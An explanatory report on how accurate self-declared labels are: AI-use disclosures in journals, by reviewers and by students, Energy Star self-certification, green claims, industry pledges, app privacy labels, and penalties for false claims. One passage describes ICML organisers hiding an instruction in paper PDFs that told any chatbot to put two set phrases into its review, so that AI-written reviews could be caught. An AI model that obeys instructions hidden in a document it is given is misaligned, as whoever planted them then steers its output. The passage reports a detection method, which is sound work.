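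Finkel himself included a "certification of human origin" in his earlier book *Powering Up*, declaring that AI had played no part in its authorship beyond web searches, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Former chief scientist and pandemic hero, Alan Finkel*. Readers could not check this, but given his reputation, few probably felt the need to. An unknown author would gain much less from the same declaration.

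## How accurate have AI-use declarations been?

Human-made seals are too new to have much of a track record. Scientific and medical journals have a longer one, because since 2023 thousands of them have begun requiring authors to declare AI help with a paper. Several research teams have compared those declarations with estimates of how many authors used AI. They found that many more authors used AI than declared it, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how they measured it.

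### How many authors declare AI use?

Some studies have counted authors' answers about AI use when they submitted a paper. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covered the 13 medical journals of the JAMA Network. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 journals, and *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors and Reviewers* (Sarachaga and Steffens) covered *Eurosurveillance*, a journal about infectious diseases.

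Other researchers searched published articles for a printed statement on AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covered papers from across the sciences, while *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covered one large journal, *JAMA Network Open*. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) and *Lexical Diffusion* (Inooka, Yuki and Nishiguchi, 2026) each covered a single medical field.

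| Counted by | Where authors declared | Period | Papers | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarachaga and Steffens | On submission | Sept 2023 – Nov 2024 | 961 | 7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | On submission | Apr – Nov 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Perlis and colleagues | On submission | Sept 2023 – May 2025 | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| Inooka and colleagues | In the article | Jan 2024 – May 2026 | 633 | 4.4% |
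| Ans and colleagues | In the article | Jan – June 2025 | 2,046 | 2.5% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | In the article | Jan 2022 – Mar 2025 | 7,251 | 0.2% |
| He and Bu | In the article | From 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |

The share of papers declaring AI use is low but rising. At the JAMA Network, it grew from 1.6% of submissions in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. In *Ophthalmology Science*, 4 of 172 articles (2.3%) declared AI use in 2024, and 16 of 211 (7.6%) did in the issues up to May 2026.

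Two of the counts cover *JAMA Network Open*. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted to it, but only 0.2% of its published articles disclosed AI help with the writing. Part of the difference arises because Wolfrath and colleagues, who counted the published articles, started from before ChatGPT existed, left out uses such as data analysis, and searched the acknowledgements for ten product names. But some declarations may also reach the editor without reaching the readers they are meant to inform.

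The 51 statements that Ans and colleagues found averaged only 43 words. A few denied any AI use. Most of the rest admitted using AI for language editing or transcription, and only three admitted using it for drafting. Ans and colleagues suspect that authors have settled on a "safe" form of disclosure, in which they name the tool and take responsibility but reveal little about what the tool did.

### What do AI detectors suggest?

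To find out how many authors should have declared AI use, most teams used software that estimates whether a text came from AI. Any false alarm from this software makes an honest author appear to have concealed AI use.

In the largest study, later published in *PNAS*, He and Bu checked 5,114 leading journals for AI policies and found that 70% had one, which nearly always required authors to disclose AI use. They then estimated the amount of AI text in 5.2 million abstracts from 2021 to mid-2025, using the frequency of adjectives that chatbots favour. AI text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

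That result is less damning than it sounds, because only 27 of the journals banned AI, and a disclosure rule isn't meant to stop people using it. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some rules may have been too recent to affect the papers they studied.

They found 76 disclosures in the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could get. In the first quarter of 2025, when the disclosure rate had reached 0.43%, they put the ratio of estimated AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1, which implies estimated use of around 17%. The ratio is rough because their method gives an estimate for a whole group of papers and can't distinguish polishing from ghostwriting. They also searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed declarations that a few journals collect in a cover letter or an online form. Two-thirds of the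 76 came from journals with AI policies. If those journals' share of papers is about the same as their share of all journals, authors under a disclosure rule were no more likely to disclose than authors without one.

The most convincing detector study comes from the American Association for Cancer Research, because it began with a test of the detector. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran the software over manuscripts submitted to the association's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. The software flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, a false positive rate of 0.22%. It flagged 2,749 of the 11,959 abstracts from 2024, or 23%. At the earlier rate, only about 26 of those would be false positives.

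*Nature* reported that by early 2025 the detector was flagging 36% of abstracts, while 9% of authors declared AI use. Even if every author who declared AI use was among those flagged, three-quarters of the flagged abstracts had no declaration.

The false positive rate may have risen since 2022, because scientists who read a lot of AI prose could start to write like it. Inooka and colleagues found that words typical of chatbots became more common even in articles with no AI declaration. Either undeclared AI use or imitation could explain this increase.

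Wolfrath and colleagues used a less reliable detector. It flagged 195 of their 7,251 articles, and only six of those (3.1%) disclosed AI help. But it had also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before chatbots became popular, so many of the 195 may be false positives. If 1% of all the articles, about 73, were false positives, the share of real users who disclosed would still be only about 5%. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use. Such misses make AI use look rarer than it is, but they don't change the share that disclosed as long as the detector misses undisclosed use equally often.

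The widest reported gap between detected and declared AI use deserves the least weight. Sweeney and colleagues examined 196 articles in ten leading orthopaedic journals that all required disclosure. They reported AI-generated content in 89.8% of the articles and a public disclosure in 1.0%, according to Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026) in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*. No other estimate for medical journals comes close to 90%. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged about 11% of articles in March 2025. Kelly and colleagues warn that detectors raise a meaningful number of false alarms on heavily edited prose, and published surgical papers are usually heavily edited.

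### What is the evidence without detectors?

For *Artificial Intelligence Use and Acknowledgment in Medical Research Writing Among Chinese Scholars*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues surveyed reviewers for the *Chinese Medical Journal* in January 2025. Of the 159 who replied, 93 had used AI in writing papers. Only 29% had ever declared it, apparently 27 of those 93 users. More than half of the people invited didn't reply, and some respondents may have published in journals with no disclosure rule. But the survey asked people directly instead of using a detector, and its result is close to the one from the cancer journals, with roughly a quarter of users declaring.

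Survey answers probably understate AI use. A study of nearly 1,400 Vietnamese undergraduates in 2023 concluded that students cheated with AI almost three times as much as they admitted, according to The Cheat Sheet's newsletter post *Research*.

Students have declared AI use at about the same rate as the cancer researchers. King's Business School in London required students to declare any AI help with their assessments on a form. Kohli reports in *Disclosure or Disarray?* that Chahna Gonsalves, a senior lecturer at the school, found that 74% of those who used AI did not declare it. Gonsalves told Kohli that the school had no real way to verify the forms and that students had "no compelling incentive to be truthful".

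Some undeclared AI use is obvious from the published text. Alex Glynn, a researcher at the University of Louisville, collects published papers that contain wording only a chatbot would be likely to produce. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, analysed the first 500 and found that they seemed to be more common in journals with higher citation counts and higher publication fees, which can best afford to catch them. The collection shows that authors, reviewers and editors can all miss, or ignore, a plain breach. It can't show how common undeclared use is, because nobody knows how many authors removed the evidence.

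### What happened when reviewers promised not to use AI?

The most revealing evidence comes from peer reviewers, who assess papers before publication. Many journals forbid reviewers to use AI, so those who declare it are admitting a breach, and few do. Science Editor (2025) reports that 0.7% of JAMA Network reviewers declared AI use between July 2023 and March 2025. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports that a third of 348 researchers surveyed by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, said they used AI to support their reviewing. After the cancer journals banned AI in reviews in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34, then began climbing again.

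The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences, offered its 2026 reviewers a choice between a rule that allowed limited AI help and one that allowed none. The organisers applied the stricter rule only to reviewers who had asked for it or had said they were happy with either.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers checked. In each paper's PDF, the organisers included an instruction, invisible to human readers, that told any chatbot to use two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use the right pair by accident. Someone also read every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged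 even one review.

The organisers caught 795 reviews written with AI by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. Of those reviewers, 398 had papers of their own under consideration, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

The method could catch only careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the result. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and in tests some chatbots ignored the instruction. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among people who had promised not to use it must be higher. If half of all reviews had come under the stricter rule, for example, the rate would be about 2%, not counting any the method missed.

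### Is it lying or confusion?

The ICML reviewers had agreed to use no AI at all, which left little room for misunderstanding. Journal authors can more easily misunderstand what they have to declare. Most AI use in papers is polishing, and 87% of the BMJ Group authors who declared AI use said they had used it to improve their writing. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require a declaration when AI revises or edits a text but not when it checks grammar or spelling. A chatbot that tidies a paragraph does both at once. One academic, commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026), has used voice-recognition software, which is also a form of AI, for years because of a disability and would resent having to put it in the same category as ChatGPT.

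*Nature* surveyed 5,000 academics. According to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, 28% had used AI to edit their papers and around 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles. If nobody did both, editors made up 28 of every 36 users. If every editor also honestly believed that polishing was exempt, confusion could account for as much as three-quarters of undeclared use. That estimate is high, because some editors must have understood the rule. Deliberate concealment could account for anywhere from a modest share of undeclared use to most of it.

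Other answers suggest the share is not negligible. Ans and colleagues cite the *Nature* survey's question about using AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had done this, and another 47% hadn't but would be willing to. The 17% is hard to reconcile with the 8% above, so the exact figure is doubtful. But people who say they would be willing to hide AI writing are not confused about the rules.

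Student surveys suggest the same. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* reports a YouGov poll in which 41% to 58% of students who had used AI to create graded work, depending on the type of use, called that use unacceptable. In a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities, 67% of AI users said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to, according to the same publication's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Up to a third of AI users did not say this, even in a survey.

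He and Bu attribute some of the non-disclosure to fear, since authors may worry that editors and reviewers will think less of a paper if they admit to AI help. Trust experiments by Schilke and Reimann suggest that this worry is justified. At the cancer journals, editors rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text substantially more often before peer review, though perhaps because those manuscripts were worse. He and Bu call the authors' behaviour a "cautious approach". Glynn told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest.

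Glynn is right that fear is a motive for concealment, so an author who knows the rule and stays silent out of fear has still misled the journal. But Glynn also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure because the term has no clear boundary. That vagueness gives reason to think many silent authors did not know they were breaking a rule.

Clearer rules would at least make it easier to interpret a missing declaration. Kelly and colleagues suggest that every author should sign an itemised list of possible AI uses. An author who ticks "no" beside "drafted any part of the text" couldn't later claim that the question was vague. Kelly and colleagues admit they can't show that clearer questions would produce more honest answers.

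### Would human-made labels do better?

A journal author who used AI can break a disclosure rule by saying nothing, but a novelist who used AI and wants a "human-written" seal has to apply for it, sign a false statement and often pay a fee. Many people who would leave out a disclosure would probably not lie to get a seal.

Of every 100 manuscripts at the cancer journals in early 2025, about 36 contained AI text and 9 came with a declaration. Of the 91 without one, about 27, or 30%, contained AI text. If the journals had stamped "human-made" on every undeclared manuscript, nearly a third of the stamps would have been false. Suppose instead that authors had to apply for the stamp, and that half of the 64 who used no AI did so, along with 3 of the 27 who had concealed their use. Then 3 of the 35 stamps, or 9%, would be false. The 3 is a guess, but the false share will be lower than 30% whenever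 authors who conceal AI use are less likely to apply than honest ones.

A journal author who denies using AI avoids some suspicion but doesn't earn a higher price for a label. Because journal authors had little to gain from a false answer, their record could be a poor guide to a market where sellers can profit from one.

The ICML reviewers are the closest parallel to authors with a seal. They had voluntarily promised to use no AI, and breaking the promise saved them hours of work. They also had more to lose than most authors with a seal, because the organisers could reject their papers. Even so, at least 506 broke the promise in the most easily detected way. Only a few per cent of the promises may have been broken, which would be a respectable record for a book seal. But the conference could catch some of the reviewers who broke their promise, while the writers' organisations have no way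 to catch authors who do the same.

### What do readers infer from a missing label?

Since most people who use AI don't declare it, a missing declaration should be only weak evidence that a paper was written without AI. In *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged 2.6% of articles without a disclosure, compared with 2.7% of all articles.

Readers may infer more than that when they see labels on some works and not on others. Todasco and Cesare's byline experiment did not test this, but research on false news did. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings more believable. Readers apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story and found it true. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

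AI labels could easily have a similar effect. Suppose 40 of every 100 pictures on a website are AI-made and their makers label 4 of them. A viewer who used to be wary of every picture, and who now trusts the 96 unlabeled ones, will be wrong about 36.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because readers could then tell that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. A website could similarly label human-made pictures as well as AI-made ones, so that a picture with neither label would count as unknown. But in the experiment, "verified" meant that a fact-checker had looked at the story. A human-made label that rests on the maker's word would give viewers less reason to believe the marked pictures, even if it taught them to doubt the unmarked ones.

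## What happened when sellers vouched for their own green and privacy labels?

Authors have been declaring AI use for only about three years, but manufacturers have vouched for their own products' energy use since the early 1990s. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a label for energy-efficient products, in 1992 and relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims for the first 18 years. Two teams of government investigators tested the label at about the same time and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

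### How a petrol-powered alarm clock earned an Energy Star

To get the label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, then submitted a form with each product's energy figures and certified that the product met the standard. A few categories, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, also required independent laboratory results. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had listed over 40,000 models this way.

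The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this process. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how its investigators invented four companies, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. The EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE), which then ran the programme together, accepted all four companies within two weeks and approved 15 of the products. They rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

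One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". Software processed that application and alerted a person only if the figures looked odd. EPA officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. When a figure looked odd, officials emailed the fake company to ask whether it was right and accepted the answer. They did this for a dehumidifier listed as 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list. A fake computer monitor won approval in 30 minutes.

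Only four of the 20 products needed outside evidence. The investigators claimed that a trade body had tested their ventilating fan. Officials asked the trade body, which had never heard of the fan, and rejected it. They also rejected a light bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. For an air cleaner, the investigators left the safety file number blank, but officials approved it after the investigators confirmed by email that it met the standard. The fourth product, a string of lights with test results from an invented laboratory, never got an answer. Requiring outside evidence helped only when officials got it directly from the outside body.

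The Authors Guild's identity check would have stopped GAO's invented companies, but not a real company with an invented alarm clock. The officials also made much the same argument about liability as the Guild, saying the law against false statements to the government would deter manufacturers. GAO pointed out that some forms didn't mention this law and others cited the wrong part of the legal code.

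### Were the real labels true?

GAO had shown how easily someone could get the label by lying, but not how many manufacturers had lied. The EPA's Office of Inspector General had just looked into that in *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009). Its staff bought two units each of 60 labelled models, all monitors, printers or DVD and audio equipment, and had a government laboratory measure them. Of the 120 units, 118 met the standard. The two that failed were the same model of printer.

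The self-declared labels were almost all accurate, partly because the standard was easy to meet. The inspectors also bought 30 units without the label, and 18 of them met it. Labelled DVD and audio products had to use less than one watt on standby, and they averaged 0.56. A manufacturer has no reason to lie about passing a test that its product passes anyway. But the easy standard also meant that the label told buyers little, and two of the ten unlabelled DVD and audio units used less power than 95% of the labelled ones. Similarly, few authors would need to lie to get a human-made seal with a generous definition, such as Authortegrity's requirement that a person write half the book, but readers would learn little from it.

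Household appliances did worse. In 2010, when manufacturers still certified most products themselves, DOE began testing labelled models from seven product types. DOE (2012) reports that its laboratories first measured one unit of each of 239 models, and that 44 (18%) missed the standard by more than 5%. After further tests on some of these, DOE referred 24 models (10% of the 239) to the EPA for action. All 19 water heaters passed, but DOE referred 17% of the room air conditioners and 22% of the freezers.

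Not all of these false labels were lies. Haier investigated four of its freezer models and concluded that a defective part might have made them use more energy than the company had reported. Laboratory testing can establish that a label is false without establishing that anyone meant to deceive, but the buyer's electricity bill is the same either way.

False Energy Star claims can be caught because anyone can buy the appliance and measure its energy consumption. Rivals have the equipment and the motive to do so. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, DOE eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. One test also covers every unit of the same model. A novelist who suspects that a rival's book carries a false human-made seal has no comparable test.

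### What outside certification changed

The two agencies were already planning reforms when the alarm clock scandal broke. Since 1 January 2011, manufacturers have had to get a product tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body before they can use the label. Certifiers also retest products taken from shop shelves. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) found that manufacturers generally liked the programme but worried about the cost of certification, and some were considering taking part less.

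Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013) gives an overall compliance rate of 93% for 2012. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) puts it at 94% for 2023.

| Results from | Tests made | Products | Who certified them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Office of Inspector General | 2008–09 | 60 models of electronics | Manufacturers | 2% |
| DOE | From 2010 | 239 household appliances | Mostly manufacturers | 10% |
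| Contracting Business | 2012 | All categories | Outside bodies | 7% |
| EPA | 2023 | 1,218 models, all categories | Outside bodies | 6% |

The DOE tests and the 2023 tests covered different mixes of products, so these figures probably understate how much certification helped. Both included refrigerators, freezers and room air conditioners. DOE tested 171 models of these and referred 21 (12%). In 2023 certifiers tested 140, and the EPA disqualified at most five (4%). The comparison is rough because the standards and procedures had changed and some models disqualified in 2023 had failed in earlier years. But I think certification probably cut the failure rate for these appliances by more than half.

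The current failure rate may also overstate the share of false labels on the market. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*, certifiers must test at least 10% of the models in many categories each year, and the agency can choose up to half of the models tested. If it picks models it has doubts about, randomly chosen models would fail less often.

Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 models that the EPA disqualified in 2023, even though each had gone through an outside certifier. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports that the agency now watches the makers of failing bulbs more closely. Similar scrutiny that began in 2013 led to a meaningful fall in disqualifications of compact fluorescent bulbs, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*. The quality of a certified bulb can slip over years of production, whereas an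 auditor has to examine how a printed book was written only once.

Checking labels takes staff and money. The inspector general's exercise cost $489,338 for 150 units, or about $3,300 a unit, including staff time. The certified version of Energy Star now involves more than 20 certification bodies and 500 laboratories. In May 2025 the EPA drafted plans to abolish the programme, but Congress provided $33 million to keep it going, according to Manila Bulletin's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump* (2026). In March 2026 the EPA and DOE agreed that DOE would take over the programme. The handover will finish by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR*.

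### Green claims with no fixed meaning

Energy Star has a numerical standard, but most green claims don't. In *Environmental claims in the EU*, a study for the European Commission, McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020) randomly selected 1,305 products in online shops and 1,616 advertisements from 15 countries. Of these, 35% made an explicit green claim, in words or as a logo. Assessors thought that 23% of the whole sample made at least one potentially misleading claim, which is about two-thirds of those that made any green claim.

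Legal experts then looked more closely at 150 selected claims. They asked whether each claim was clear and accurate, and whether the producer had backed it up with evidence that the public could check. They counted a claim as potentially misleading if it failed any of these tests, and 80 of the 150 (53%) failed at least one. The experts found 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated.

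The last figure is the source of a widely repeated statistic, which the European Commission's *Green claims* gives as "40% of claims have no supporting evidence". That wording is stronger than the experts' finding. They counted a claim as substantiated if the producer gave enough information on the packaging, on its website or when contacted, so a firm with good evidence and a poor website could fail. The 53% isn't a rate of lying either, since a word like "eco" can be too vague to be true or false.

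How often assessors objected depended heavily on the type of claim. Information that the law requires, such as the EU energy label on appliances, appeared on 7% of the pages and advertisements, and assessors objected to it on 2%, or roughly two in seven of those where it appeared. Claims tied to no law or public scheme appeared on 31%, and assessors objected to them on 21%, or roughly two in three. The percentages are rounded and the objections were the assessors' own opinions, but the gap is wide. Manufacturers work out their own ratings for the EU energy label, so self-declaration did comparatively well here, where the law fixes what the declaration means.

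Later reviews using different methods found similar proportions. The newspaper Dawn reports that in November 2020 the Commission and national authorities assessed 344 "seemingly dubious" claims on websites and had reason to think 42% were false or deceptive. The share among all green claims should be lower, since they started with claims that looked dubious. Delano's *4 out 10 website green claims misleading or exaggerated* reports that a review of nearly 500 sites led by Britain's competition authority found four in ten using tactics that could mislead.

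The reviewers found these problems by reading the claims and asking for evidence, and anybody could do the same with AI-use labels. Suppose a researcher picked 150 books with human-made seals and asked their authors for evidence. Seals from writers' organisations would do well on clarity because the organisations publish their definitions, while a bare "AI-free" on a photographer's profile would do badly. But the survey would be a much weaker test of whether the claims were true. John Degen has years of drafts and no interest in showing them, so his claim would be recorded as unsubstantiated, though he may well be telling the truth. An author who had asked a chatbot to invent early drafts might pass.

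### A promise from the chemical industry

Companies can also vouch for their general conduct rather than for a particular product. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the chemical industry set up Responsible Care, whose members promise to manage safety and pollution better. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in the late 1980s. For years no outsider checked whether members kept the promise, and the association did not punish those who broke it.

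In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, and found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later used data from 1988 to 2001 on more than 3,000 plants. They estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

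The same two economists found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. I suspect the accident and pollution results differ because of who bears the harm. An explosion can wreck the company's plant and kill its workers, so managers have their own reasons to keep a promise about safety, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. An unchecked label for human writing will likewise be most reliable among authors who would have written every word themselves anyway.

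In the mid-2000s the association began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. It is hard to say how much that helped. The rule applied to all members on much the same timetable, so researchers can't easily compare certified members with uncertified ones. The auditors checked whether a company had proper procedures, and a company can have these without polluting less. The same caution applies to ABC UK's certification of media companies.

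King and Lenox could test the promise only because a separate law already required factories to report their emissions. The factories supplied those figures themselves, but to a regulator and for a purpose unrelated to the label. The closest equivalent for AI-use labels would be AI companies' records of what people ask their chatbots to write. No law requires the companies to publish those records, and few people would want one, for good privacy reasons.

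### App-store privacy labels

Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to report what personal data their apps collect. It displays their answers in its App Store as a privacy label, with a note that Apple has not verified them. This is the closest digital parallel to an AI-use label, because the producer reports on something users can't see.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, tested apps' self-declared privacy labels in 2022. They searched the code of 1,759 apps for known tracking software and recorded what each app sent over the internet when it first opened. About 22% of the apps had labels saying they collected no data. Of these, 80% contained tracking software and 69% contacted a known tracking company on first launch.

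That doesn't prove that 69% of the labels were false, because an app can contact a tracking company's server without sending anything that Apple's definitions count as collected data. The labels were also somewhat informative, since 92% of the apps that admitted collecting data contacted a tracking company. But someone who picked an app because it was labeled as collecting no data would still have been tracked, or at least exposed to trackers, more often than not.

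Many of the developers were probably mistaken rather than dishonest. Tianshi Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University watched 12 developers fill in Apple's form. Some misread its definitions or didn't know what data the ready-made code in their apps collected, and they sometimes declared too much and sometimes too little. Authors can likewise be unsure whether using a grammar checker counts as AI use, or whether a freelance cover designer used AI. An itemised form like the one Kelly and colleagues want for journals would help with misread definitions, but it wouldn't help authors find out what their suppliers did.

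Researchers can catch false privacy labels because an app has to send data somewhere to collect it, and they can watch it do so on their own phones. Opening a novel produces no similar evidence of whether AI was used to write it. The method would work for some software, such as a game that calls on a chatbot to write its dialogue during play, but it would miss dialogue that the game's makers had generated beforehand.

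In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for privacy online, compared the privacy labels of 40 of the most popular apps in Google's app store with the apps' privacy policies. It found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. Like the label, a privacy policy is the company's own statement, but lawyers tend to write it with lawsuits in mind, so it can include things that the label leaves out.

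The US Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material when they register a work, and its records are public. Anyone could therefore check whether the author of a novel with a human-made seal had told the office something different. This would cost almost nothing and would catch some careless authors, but not those who also lied to the office.

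## Can penalties for false claims replace checks beforehand?

The Authors Guild relies on the fear of a lawsuit to keep its declarations honest. Regulators have policed green marketing in much the same way for decades. Companies make claims without prior approval, and some pay a penalty later if an authority finds a claim false. This approach costs honest sellers very little. Whether it deters dishonest ones depends on how often authorities bring cases, how long the cases take and how the penalties compare with what companies earned from the false claims.

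### Who can bring a case?

In the United States, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the law firm Katten (2024), the FTC considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect what they buy. The FTC also objects if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for a claim when making it. It can therefore win by showing that a company had no evidence, without proving that the claim was false.

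Competitors can also sue under Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, over false advertising that is likely to harm their business, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Deceived customers can't sue under that section. PYMNTS reports in *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) that state attorneys general now use their states' consumer laws to police AI products.

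In the European Union, national authorities enforce consumer law, and sellers must be able to produce evidence for their factual claims.

### Twelve years to punish false bamboo

In 2022 the FTC acted against the American retailers Kohl's and Walmart for selling rayon as bamboo. Manufacturers can make rayon from bamboo, but the process uses toxic chemicals and releases hazardous pollutants. The retailers had advertised some of the products as "free of harmful chemicals". Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million, which the FTC called by far the largest penalties in this area.

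The FTC could seek these penalties only because it had already warned both retailers. Under the power it used, it must show that a company knew its conduct was unlawful and that the FTC had earlier issued a written decision against the same conduct. According to FTC guidance, both retailers received warning letters in January 2010. Davis+Gilbert's *$5.5 Million FTC Settlements for Bamboo Textile and Environmental Benefit Claims* reports that they were among 78 retailers to get one.

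The penalties came 12 years after the letters and covered marketing since at least 2015. Delay weakens deterrence because a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a penalty seven years away as if it were about half the size.

The FTC gave no sales figures for the products in its announcement, but said each retailer marketed at least two dozen of them. Walmart's penalty was therefore at most $125,000 a product, or about $17,000 for each year since 2015. A chain that size could easily have earned more than that from one popular set of sheets. The full $3 million penalty equaled about three minutes of Walmart's total sales, which exceeded $500 billion a year.

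### Bigger penalties in Australia

Australian courts have been much tougher on investment funds. Active Super, a pension fund, claimed that its ethical screens eliminated or restricted certain investments, but held some of them anyway. The Federal Court ordered it to pay A$10.5 million, according to *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025) by ASIC, Australia's regulator of companies and financial services. Bird & Bird's *Australia* lists two earlier penalties, A$11.3 million for Mercer Super and A$12.9 million for Vanguard, both in 2024.

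The judge in the Vanguard case said the penalty was many multiples of what the company had earned from managing the fund, according to Money Management. If the penalty was ten times those earnings, a false claim like Vanguard's would lose money on average once the chance of exposure passed 10%. The case was also fairly quick, taking 14 months from ASIC's announcement to the penalty.

Large penalties can harm the people who were misled. In *ASIC v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), the Active Super case, the Federal Court of Australia considered whether to set the penalty so that it did not directly harm the fund's members, whom the fund had misled.

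Few greenwashing cases in Australia reach court. In the two years to June 2024, ASIC started three court cases over greenwashing, issued 19 infringement notices and got companies to correct their statements 60 times, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The notices totalled A$270,360, or about A$14,200 each, so most of the companies that ASIC caught paid little or nothing. If doubtful green claims are anywhere near as common in Australia as McGuinn and colleagues found them to be in Europe, ASIC's 82 interventions can have reached only a small fraction of them.

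False claims by funds are also unusually easy to catch, because funds keep records of everything they own and ASIC can compare those records with what the funds promised.

### Fines without a court in Britain

Since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court. In the first year it opened investigations into 14 businesses, sent 157 advisory and warning letters and imposed £4.7 million in fines, according to Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026). The CMA concentrated on pricing tactics rather than green claims.

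Nearly all of the £4.7 million came from two cases. In one, the AA, which runs driving schools, left a compulsory booking fee out of the prices it first showed online. Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026) reports that the CMA fined it £4.2 million and that it also had to refund more than £760,000. If the refunds were roughly what the hidden fee had earned, the fine and refunds together were about six and a half times the AA's gain. Hiding the fee would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught was above 15%.

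The chance of detection is probably high in this case, since anyone who reaches the checkout can see the fee. Osborne Clarke's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumers Act (DMCCA)* says the CMA found the cases by using AI agents to monitor online shopping at scale. The investigations began in November 2025 and the AA was fined in April 2026, a much shorter wait than in the bamboo case.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, has been more active on green claims. It uses AI to look for suspect advertisements and has ruled against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry. According to Mondaq, the ASA told Superdry to explain its future claims and hold strong evidence for absolute ones.

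### Making the seller prove it

Canada tried to make enforcement easier by putting the burden of proof on companies. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies making environmental claims about their business to back them up using an "internationally recognised methodology". The change also let private parties take such claims to the Competition Tribunal, as an article on Mondaq explains, so campaigners would no longer have to wait for the government to act.

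The government soon retreated, saying it wanted to support investment certainty. In March 2026 a new law dropped the methodology requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases under that provision, Kuzma and Rudge report. Companies must still have "adequate and proper substantiation", and they still bear the burden of proof. Private parties can still challenge the claims under broader prohibitions, according to Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*.

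A similar burden of proof could matter even more for human-made labels, because an authority would struggle to prove that a novelist had used a chatbot. It could instead ask the novelist for drafts, and someone who had generated the book and had none to show would lose the case.

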